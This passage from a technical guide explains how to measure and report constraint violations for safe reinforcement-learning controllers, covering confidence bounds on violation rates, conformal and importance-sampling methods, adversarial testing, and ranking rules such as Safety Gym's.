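In all six rows, the reward after recovery was within 0.3% of the reward before the violation. The ratio of these two rewards can mislead because the controller keeps learning during a recovery, so a long recovery can end with a higher reward even if the correction itself was harmful. The ratio also fails when rewards are close to zero or negative. If the reward improves from −2 to −1, the ratio is 0.5, which looks like a loss of half the reward. One method in *CSPO* did end with a negative average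 reward, −1.36 on the CarButton task. The difference in reward is a safer measure in such cases.

### What "violation rate" means in training papers

A "violation rate" in a paper on training often counts training epochs or episodes, while a safety case for a finished controller needs the share of test runs with violations. The violation frequency in *CSPO* also leaves out the first 30% of training. This makes sense for studying whether a method settles down, but on hardware this period may be the most dangerous. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports a reduction in violations of up to 74%, but this is also measured during training, so it doesn't show that the final controller breaks its limit 74% less often.

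Rates per epoch can understate or overstate the rates for single episodes. An epoch of 20,000 steps contains about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps and counts as safe if their average cost is within the limit. By this measure, the CarGoal1 controller that exceeded its budget in over a third of its runs would count as safe.

A good controller's epochs can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose its true mean cost is 24 and episode costs have a standard deviation of 20. The average of 20 episodes then has a standard error of about 4.5, so about 41% of epochs would average above the limit of 25 even though the controller never changes. Algorithms that aim to use the whole budget will have many such epochs. Cumulative overshoot helps distinguish them from serious violations, because an epoch averaging 26 adds only 1 to the total excess, while one averaging 250 adds 225.

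## How many runs a safety claim needs

A controller that completes 50 test runs without breaking its constraint has an observed episode violation rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. A controller that violates the constraint in 2% of its runs still has a 36% chance of completing all 50 without a violation.

### What a clean record establishes

Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

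upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a controller completes n independent test runs without violating a safety constraint, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, its probability of a violation per run, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A controller with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a violation. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the episode violation probability |
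|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, some controllers had no violations in ten trials. Ten clean trials are compatible with a true violation rate of one in four. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, which is more than eight hours of driving if each run lasts 10 seconds.

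The bound assumes a single test of an unchanged controller. Suppose a team keeps adjusting its controller and repeating the 50-run test until one test is clean. If the adjustments do nothing and the true rate stays at 5.8%, each test has a 5% chance of being clean, so the team has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A report should therefore list the failed tests too.

### Exact intervals when some runs contain violations

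For k violating runs out of n, the Clopper-Pearson interval has these limits at 95% confidence:

- The lower limit is the p at which k or more violating runs would have a probability of 2.5%.
- The upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%.

Statistical software computes them as quantiles of the beta distribution:

lower = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1), upper = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k),

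where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n.

Controller A had a violation in one run out of five. If the true probability of a violation in a run were 0.716, the probability of no violating runs in five would be 0.002 and the probability of exactly one would be 0.023, for a total of 0.025. The upper limit is therefore 71.6%, and the lower limit is 0.5%. For controller B, which had a violation in all five runs, the interval is 47.8% to 100%.

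This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the bound for clean runs allows the full 5% on one side. For 50 clean runs, the two-sided version gives an upper bound of 7.1% instead of 5.8%, so a report should identify the version used.

An evaluator can still make a strong claim after a violation, but needs more runs to support it. Keeping the one-sided bound below 0.1% takes about 4,740 runs if one of them contains a violation and about 6,300 if two do.

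The textbook formula based on the normal distribution is unsuitable for small counts. It gives A a range from −15% to 55%, and it gives any record with no violations an interval of zero width. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) classifies this formula and several refinements of it as unsound, because their intervals contain the true value at the stated confidence level only on average over all possible values of p, and less often for some of them. The paper recommends Clopper-Pearson intervals, which achieve at least the stated level for every p.

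### Software that chooses the number of runs

Statistical model checking estimates a system's properties from random runs and states how reliable the estimates are. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes a free tool that does this for learned controllers in any simulator with the widely used Gymnasium interface. The user defines a property of a run, such as whether the robot hit an obstacle. The tool either performs a fixed number of runs and reports a confidence interval, or keeps adding runs until the interval is narrow enough.

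By default, PyDSMC uses the approximate formulas, so an evaluator with a safety claim to support should switch on the sound methods. In a test on a grid with moving obstacles, the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and counted the estimate as settled after 1,000 runs. The exact interval for no collisions in 1,000 runs extends to 0.37%. (The controller reached its goal in only 49% of runs, because it often stood still until time ran out.)

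Adding runs until the interval is narrow enough can also invalidate the guarantee, even with exact intervals. Budde and colleagues explain that an interval's width depends on the estimate. A lucky series of clean runs narrows the interval and ends the test while the estimate is misleading. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. PyDSMC's sound method for an absolute error sets this number by assuming the worst case, a probability of 50%.

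The target precision needs as much thought as the method. PyDSMC's default is a relative error of 5%, which for a violation probability p takes roughly

n ≈ 1,537 × (1 − p)/p

runs. That is about 152,000 runs for p = 1% and 1.5 million for p = 0.1%. An absolute error of 5 percentage points takes far fewer runs, but cannot distinguish a violation rate of 4% from zero. For most safety claims, an upper bound is enough.

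### Why steps do not count as extra runs

Of the 500 steps in Controller A's log, 20 are violations. Treating the steps as independent gives an interval of about 2.5% to 6.1% for the step violation rate. But all 20 violations belong to one event in one run, so the log contains little more information than "one bad run out of five". An interval calculated from the step violation rates of the five runs (0% in four runs and 20% in the other) is 4% plus or minus 11 percentage points. This interval is crude, since it includes negative rates, but its width is more realistic.

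Fifty clean runs of 100 steps make 5,000 clean steps, which would put the step violation rate below 0.06% if the steps were independent. Without independence, the bound on the step rate is 5.8%, the same as for runs, because a violating run could violate the constraint at every step.

Runs can also depend on each other. In a simulator without randomness, 50 runs from the same start state all repeat the same run. If an evaluator makes 100 runs in each of ten layouts and the layout largely determines whether a violation occurs, the test is closer to ten independent runs than to 1,000. The evaluator should then draw a new layout for every run or calculate the interval from each layout's results.

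### Variation between runs and variation between seeds

A test of one trained network supports a claim about that network. Training again with another seed produces a different network, so a claim about the training method needs several seeds. If S seeds have n runs each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_seed / S + σ²_run / (S × n),

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between the networks' true averages and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs of one network. More runs per network reduce only the second term.

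Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran five seeds per method and 1,000 episodes per seed. They averaged each network's episodes, then calculated a 95% interval from the five averages using Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of seeds. The interval's half-width is 1.24 times the standard deviation of the five averages, so a reader can divide it by 1.24 to see how much the networks differed.

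The CarGoal1 controller with a limit on average cost had a mean cost of 24.4 ± 0.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 between networks. The published figures also imply a standard deviation of at least 16 between single episodes. Chance alone would make averages of 1,000 such episodes vary by about 0.5, so there is no sign that the five networks differed in mean cost.

By contrast, the networks for the CarGoal2 controller with three separate budgets probably did differ. With all budgets at zero, the mean cost was 4.30 ± 2.18, so the standard deviation between networks was about 1.8. If each network again had 1,000 episodes, chance alone would explain that spread only if single episodes had a standard deviation of about 56, or 13 times the mean. Running more episodes per network would therefore probably not make the interval much narrower.

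Pooling the runs hides such differences. Suppose four networks have no violations in 1,000 runs each and a fifth has 100. The pooled rate is 2%, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%, but no network has a rate near 2%. Someone who plans to train a sixth network needs to know that one of the five was bad. The interval for the share of bad networks is 0.5% to 71.6%, the same as for controller A's runs. Even if all five networks were good, the upper bound on that share would be 45%, and getting it below 10% would take 29 networks, all of them good.

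Testing only the best network is reasonable if that is the one people will use. In *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Sauer (2025) trained six algorithms with five seeds each and used PyDSMC to test each algorithm's best network. On a simulated racing task, the best PPO-Lag network was safe. But PPO-Lag averaged 31,280 violations in training across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 20,232, and Sauer suspects that most of the other networks had not learned to be safe. The result supports using that network, but not expecting PPO-Lag to produce another like it. The best of several networks also scores well partly by luck, so the evaluator should choose it on one set of runs and test it on new ones, as Sauer did.

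Training scores cannot replace these new runs. When Gros and colleagues tested controllers repeatedly during training, the training curve mostly lay outside the interval from the test runs. The curve also peaked at a different time from the controller's true performance.

### Why the worst clearance falls as runs are added

The lowest clearance in a test can only stay the same or fall when the evaluator adds a run. Suppose the minimum clearance of a run is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 m and a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The worst of n runs is then, on average:

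| Runs | Worst minimum clearance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 m |
| 100 | 0.17 m |
| 1,000 | 0.14 m |

Judged by its worst value, a controller tested 1,000 times would look 8 cm worse than an identical one tested ten times. If two controllers have different numbers of runs, the evaluator can repeatedly draw random subsets of the larger set, each the size of the smaller set, and average the subsets' worst values.

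A quantile does not depend on the number of runs. In this example, 5% of runs have a clearance below 0.22 m, and extra runs only make the estimate of that figure more precise. Bounding the quantile with confidence does require a minimum number of runs. With 59 runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls in the worst 5% of the distribution, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The lowest clearance in 59 runs is therefore a lower bound on the 5% quantile with 95% confidence.

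### A conformal bound on the next run

Conformal prediction uses past runs to bound the score of a future one, without assuming a normal or any other particular distribution.

1. Choose a score for which higher is worse, such as the minimum h of a run with its sign reversed.
2. Make n runs with the finished controller, called calibration runs, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable probability that the next run exceeds the bound.
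4. Calculate l = (1 − δ)(n + 1) and round it up.
5. Use the l-th score as the bound. The next run's score is at or below it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method works because the next run, if it comes from the same conditions, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks above the l-th score is at most (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

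The l-th score has to exist, so n must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. A 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a 99.9% bound needs 999. With exactly 19 runs, the 95% bound is the worst score. With five runs, the worst score bounds the next run's score with a probability of 5/6, or 83%. With that probability, A's next run will have a minimum h of at least −0.20 m, and B's at least −0.03 m.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to neural networks that steer a simulated car past obstacles to a target. Each run's score was the total distance by which it strayed outside a series of safe boxes and the target, so zero meant a safe and successful run. For each of three starting points, all 1,000 runs scored zero. With δ = 0.001, l is 1,000, so the bound is zero and the next run is safe with a probability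 of at least 99.9%. Each run took about 0.025 seconds to simulate, so 1,000 runs took less than half a minute.

The bound for clean runs looks weaker than the conformal one. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below 0.30%. Both statements are correct, because the conformal probability averages over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, as well as over the next run. It does not establish that this controller fails in less than 0.1% of its runs. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of producing 1,000 clean ones. For the same reason, a threshold set at the worst of 19 runs has a 38% chance of covering less than 95% of future runs. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence of covering at least 95% needs 59 runs.

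The guarantee also covers only one future run. The probability that none of the next m runs is worse than the worst of n calibration runs may be as low as n/(n + m), which is 50% for 1,000 calibration runs and 1,000 future ones.

Finally, future runs have to resemble the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues drew start states and disturbances independently from fixed ranges, and the guarantee holds for those ranges. A wet floor or retraining the controller after calibration can invalidate it.

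### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

If a controller fails once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator needs about a million ordinary runs to see ten failures. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. As DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains, the correction gives each run a weight:

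weight = probability of its conditions in ordinary use / probability of its conditions in the test.

For example, suppose that one run in 1,000 takes place on ice, and that a robot fails in half of its icy runs and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary runs have a 61% chance of producing no failures. If the evaluator makes half of the 1,000 test runs icy, about 250 will fail. Each icy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05%. Its standard error is about 0.003 percentage points. Matching that precision would take about 670,000 ordinary runs.

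The weights also make the method fragile. A run without ice has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure on dry ground would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, making it five times as large.

Binomial intervals no longer apply, because a weighted result is not simply 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They draw a share α of the start states from a region where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary conditions, so that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

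Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs. If no run fails, the first two terms are zero. At 95% confidence and α = 0.15, the bound is then about 10/N, compared with 3/N for ordinary clean runs. The method therefore pays off only if the test does produce failures.

Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a simulated drone with a hand-designed controller that had to stay within a height range. After a million runs, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a reference value of about 1.37%. The improvement is small, and a failure rate above 1% is not rare. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) covers rarer events. Its method accurately estimated failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000,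 and its advantage over two older methods grew as failures became rarer. However, it was tested on numerical examples from engineering reliability, not on learned controllers.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes an example with three separate failure regions, where one method never found the third and so gave biased estimates. Some runs under ordinary conditions guard against this, but a small number of them may also miss that region. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn more generally that speeding up the sampling can make the probabilities misleading.

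Long runs cause another difficulty if the evaluator changes the disturbances at every step, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 0.9, the run has a weight of about 0.00003. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method in which the choice of disturbance depends on the current state. On four systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

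Subset simulation avoids weights by splitting a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose one run in ten comes within 0.2 m of the boundary, one in ten of those comes within 0.1 m, and one in ten of those crosses it. The probability of a violation is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The evaluator can estimate each factor from a moderate number of runs, generating the later stages from the runs that have come closest to the boundary so far. Selecting those runs is another reason to log h at every step. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but find them limited when a scenario has many variables.

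### Why failures found by search do not give a rate

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to make the controller fail. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, at each step. Its reward is higher for failures that need only likely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable way to make the controller fail. In one application, it searched for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision involving aircraft equipped with a prototype collision avoidance system.

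An adversarial search picks runs that are likely to fail, so 40 failures in 1,000 runs do not imply a failure rate of 4%. A better adversary would have found more. The probability of the most likely failure is not the failure rate either, because the rate combines the probabilities of all possible failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* therefore treats finding a failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

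A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the controller may be safe or the adversary may be weak. The bound for clean runs does not apply, because the runs are neither independent nor drawn from ordinary conditions. Search is most useful before the final test, while engineers can still fix what it finds. The repaired controller then needs a new set of ordinary runs, because the old ones tested the earlier version.

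## Comparing controllers when the metrics disagree

An evaluator who computes several metrics may find that each controller scores better on some of them. The table shows the results for controllers A and B from the worked example.

| Metric | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step violation rate | 4% | 4% | equal |
| Episode violation rate (95% interval) | 20% (0.5% to 71.6%) | 100% (47.8% to 100%) | A |
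| Violation events | 1 | 10 | A |
| Longest violation | 2 s | 0.2 s | B |
| Median of the run minima | 0.28 m | −0.02 m | A |
| Worst run minimum | −0.20 m | −0.03 m | B |
| Mean energy utilisation | 76% | 97% | A |
| Runs over 100 J | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | B |
| Expected excess energy | 8 J | 0 J | B |
| Runs with 5 J left for parking | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | A |

The choice between controllers A and B depends on what the robot is for. A leads on five rows and B on four, but that count is not a good reason to choose A, because several rows measure nearly the same thing and adding the mean violation depth would produce a tie.

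### Choosing between A and B

**A crossing is catastrophic.** If the obstacles are people and the robot carries a blade that reaches 0.30 m, every violating run is an injury, and neither controller is acceptable. A has the lower episode violation rate, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.5%, means one injury in 200 runs.

The depths still help an engineer decide which controller to repair. B's true minima could be as low as −0.08 m between samples, so keeping an extra 0.10 m away might prevent all of its crossings. The same change would not have prevented A's 0.20 m crossing, whose cause is unknown. But a wider path may take more energy, and B has only 1 to 5 J to spare.

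Suppose the obstacles are padded shelves, so brief, shallow crossings do little harm, and the warehouse accepts crossings up to 0.10 m deep that last up to half a second. B stays within both limits in every run, while A exceeds both in its fifth run. B is the better choice, but the evidence is weak, because five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

**The energy limit is hard.** Suppose the battery holds 100 J and the robot stops when it is empty. If the job ends with the run, B is better because it finishes all five runs, while A would run out of energy in its fifth. If the robot also needs 5 J to drive clear and park, A is better because it succeeds four times and B only once, but neither meets a limit that must hold in every run. With a 105 J battery, B would be better again, because its highest-energy run and the parking together take 104 J.

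The evaluator should write down the intended use and the decision rule before the test, because with ten rows to choose from, either controller is easy to justify afterwards.

### Why a safety metric needs a task metric

A controller that never moves would match or beat A and B on every row of the table. If it started in an allowed state among fixed obstacles, it would have no violations and use almost no energy.

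Learned controllers can come close to this. In the DarkRoom test by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, an agent starts at the centre of a 13-by-13 grid and must find a hidden goal among 50 hidden obstacles. It has 50 episodes to learn the layout, and the final return is the average return over the last three. The mean overruns below are calculated from the published rates and excess costs.

| Method | Final return | Episodes over budget | Mean overrun | Expected excess |
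|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.010 | 10.8% | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| A-Lag | 0.832 | 18.0% | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| Safe AD | 0.894 | 22.9% | 2.6 | 0.60 |

CDT goes over budget least often, but it almost never finds the goal. It also isn't clearly the safest method, because its overruns are the largest on average and its expected excess is higher than A-Lag's. These results may not hold for CDT in general, since Kwon, Moeini and colleagues changed how it receives the budget and did not tune it separately.

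A rule that takes reward into account can still credit a failed controller. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues award a win to the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. In the hardest version of one task, a six-legged robot has to walk with four feet off the floor. Five of the eight methods stayed within the cost limit, but their rewards were between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO, which ignores costs. P3O won with 0.1. If the rule had also required a minimum level of task performance, set before the test, no method would have won this task.

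The simplest safeguard is to sort the runs into four groups:

- task completed, no violation;
- task completed, with a violation;
- task not completed, no violation;
- task not completed, with a violation.

Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated driving routes, counts only the runs in the first group as successes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that such a success rate does not depend on how severe the failures are. It can also hide a weakness in one type of situation. The driving controller in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* succeeded on 67% of all routes, about twice the rate of the next best method. But on routes where the car had to give way, it succeeded only 40% of the time, while two methods that were weaker overall succeeded 50% of the time. The controller had no rear camera, so it could not recognise an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

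### The Safety Gym ranking rule

Along with the Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues proposed a rule for ranking controllers:

1. Every controller that breaks the constraint ranks below every controller that satisfies it.
2. Among controllers that satisfy it after equal amounts of training, one dominates another if it is better on return or on cost rate and at least as good on the other.

The rule leaves two safe controllers unranked if one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate.

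To compare algorithms across tasks, they divided each result by the result of plain PPO on the same task. For the violation, this gives

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / (C_PPO − d),

where C is the algorithm's average cost per episode, C_PPO is plain PPO's, and d is the budget of 25. A value of 0 means that the average cost is within budget, and a value of 1 means that it is as far over as plain PPO's. The table shows averages over 18 tasks with three seeds each. TRPO is an older relative of PPO, "Lag" marks the versions with an adaptive penalty, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) calculates a new penalty at every update.

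| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept 78% of plain PPO's return and 59% of its excess cost, while PPO-Lag kept 24% of the return and 3% of the excess cost. If plain PPO has a cost of 75 on some task, CPO's normalised violation of 0.593 is an overrun of about 30, and PPO-Lag's 0.026 is an overrun of 1.3. The rule therefore places the two Lagrangian methods above the other three, but it does not rank them against each other, because TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag has the lower cost rate.

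PPO-Lag's average return of 0.24 includes six tasks it failed, which used a four-legged robot called Doggo. On those tasks, its return was 0.0 and its violation was 0.021, so it nearly stayed within budget but achieved nothing. Its return on the other 12 tasks averaged 0.36. CPO had a return of 0.552 with Doggo, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than plain PPO's.

These results are historical, and they partly reflect tuning. Ray and colleagues chose the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show the best each algorithm can do. In later experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, on a task where a robot pushes a block, PPO-Lag had a reward of 25.3, about half of FOCOPS's 50.3. Changing one setting to limit the size of PPO-Lag's updates more tightly raised its reward to 81.2 and left its cost just below 25. A fair comparison therefore requires the same tuning effort for every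 method.

### The cut at the threshold

All five algorithms in the table fail the rule if it is read strictly, because even 0.018 is more than zero. Ray and colleagues therefore accept an average violation "within noise of zero". Some allowance is necessary because the formula doesn't let costs below the limit offset costs above it. For example, if a controller's measured cost varies around the limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 2, its average excess is about 0.8. However, Ray and colleagues do not define how large the noise may be, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same data.

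The CRAX results show how little can decide a ranking when the cut is sharp.

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | unsafe |
| Point Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lag | 34.3 | 24.9 | safe, wins |
| Reacher, level 3 | CRPO | 140.0 | 25.0 | unsafe |
| Reacher, level 3 | FOCOPS | 125.4 | 24.2 | safe, wins |

On Point Goal, a difference of 0.2 in cost outweighs an 8% higher reward. With ten seeds, confidence intervals on this task extend about 5% either side of the mean. If that holds for cost, the uncertainty in cost is about 1.25, far more than the 0.2 difference. In a separate experiment with three seeds and a different learning rate for its penalty, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.3 and a cost of 24.9, which would have won the comparison.

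The cutoff also treats all failures alike. When a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, CRPO had a cost of 29 and plain PPO had a cost of 1,153, yet both count as unsafe. The expected excess cost would distinguish them.

Three verdicts work better than a tolerance, which only moves the cutoff, for example from 25 to 26. A controller passes if the whole confidence interval for its mean cost is below the limit, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is otherwise undecided until there are more runs. Many constrained algorithms aim to use the whole budget, so their controllers will often be undecided. Developers can avoid this by training with a lower budget, such as 20 for a limit of 25, though this may reduce the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than raising it to 35 increased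 it.

There are still good reasons to use a fixed threshold. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing violations further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The threshold marks this point. It also stops developers from offsetting violations with performance. Without a threshold, a delivery robot could make up for any number of collisions by being fast enough.

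This argument is strongest when the limit comes from outside the test, such as the temperature at which a motor fails. The Safety Gym limit of 25 is a convention, and changing it can change the results. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to 0 on Safety Gym tasks, and the Lagrangian methods then trained unstably and could not reach a reasonable reward. When a limit is only a convention, an evaluator should test several values.

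### Priority, trade-off curves and weighted scores

The Safety Gym rule ranks controllers by safety first and performance second. Two common alternatives are to plot performance against cost and to combine both in a weighted score. Results from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) on the DroneCircle task, with a cost limit of 5, show how the three approaches differ. Five of the controllers had fixed penalties for cost during training, listed here from lenient to severe, and the sixth, O3SRL, had an adaptive penalty. The last two columns give the weighted score, reward − w × (cost ÷ limit).

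| Controller | Reward | Cost ÷ limit | Score, w = 0.02 | Score, w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty 1 | 0.90 | 18.18 | **0.536** | 0.355 |
| Fixed penalty 2 | 0.86 | 16.52 | 0.530 | 0.364 |
| Fixed penalty 3 | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.501 | 0.476 |
| Fixed penalty 4 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Fixed penalty 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.485 | **0.483** |

**Ranking by priority** removes the three controllers over the limit, then picks the remaining controller with the highest reward, O3SRL. It assumes that the limit is right and no reward can make up for exceeding it.

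**A trade-off curve**, or Pareto frontier, keeps every controller that no other controller dominates. Here it removes only fixed penalty 5, which earns less reward than fixed penalty 4 at the same cost. Someone still has to choose among the other five, but the curve shows how much the cost rises with the reward. Moving from a reward of 0.55 to 0.86, for example, multiplies the cost by almost seven. The curve is useful when nobody has set a cost limit yet. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) draws such curves for eight safety tasks and advises choosing cost limits with care, because limits vary in how restrictive they are, even within a task.

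The curve is sufficient only if its two axes capture everything important. *SHAPO* (2026) compares a training method with the standard algorithms it builds on, and plots return against cost rate on two navigation tasks. For two walking tasks, it separately plots the cost per episode. Both the standard algorithms and the new method reduced the average cost on these tasks, but only the new method consistently reduced the highest costs, a difference that averages would hide. If rare, high-cost runs matter, the evaluator can put a high quantile or the expected excess on the cost axis.

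A weighted score always produces a ranking, but a small change in the weight can change that ranking. With w = 0.02, the top-ranked controller has a cost 18 times the limit. With w = 0.03, O3SRL ranks first, with a cost 23% of the limit. The score assumes a fixed trade-off between performance and harm, and few people could say whether 0.02 or 0.03 is right.

The CARLA driving score, which *Safety2Drive* (2025) also uses, has the same problem. It can give equal scores to two drives that few people would consider equally good. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that stops halfway without any infraction.

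An evaluator who has to use a weighted score should report the weight at which the ranking changes, so that readers can judge which side of it their own use falls on. If the penalty is the percentage of violating runs plus w times the worst depth in centimetres, A's penalty is 20 + 20w and B's is 100 + 3w. A is therefore better if w is below about 4.7, and B is better above that.

Ranking the metrics by priority is usually the right way to decide whether to approve a controller, and a trade-off curve is then useful for comparing the controllers that pass. Weighted scores suit harms that people already measure in the same unit, such as the costs of electricity and worn parts.

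### What to report

The metrics to report depend on the type of constraint.

| Constraint | Main metrics | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing allowed | Episode violation rate with an upper confidence bound, worst minimum clearance | Braking margin or reachability value |
| Brief, shallow crossings allowed | Share of runs outside the tolerance, greatest depth, longest violation in seconds | Events per hour or kilometre |
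| Average cost budget | Mean utilisation with a confidence interval | Share of runs over budget, expected excess |
| Cost budget for every run | Share of runs over budget with an upper confidence bound, largest overrun | Expected excess, CVaR |
| Energy limit | Share of runs over the limit, lowest reserve after subtracting the energy for a safe finish | Peak power, gross use |
| Limit during training on hardware | Total cost, total excess calculated per episode | Largest violation, time to safety |

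Whatever the constraint, an evaluation report should include at least:

- the constraint function or budget, with its units, its tolerance, and whether it applies to every run or on average;
- the start states, disturbances and logging rate, and whether runs stopped at the first violation;
- whether a safety filter was on, and how often it changed an action;
- the number of runs and of separately trained controllers, including any earlier tests that failed;
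- the number of violating runs, with a confidence interval;
- the worst run, with its depth, duration and cost;
- the task result for the same runs, sorted into the four groups above;
- the results of a controller that does nothing and of one that ignores the constraint, tested in simulation if they could cause harm;
- the decision rule, with the date on which the evaluator fixed it;
- a file with the results of every run, so that readers with a different use can apply their own rule.
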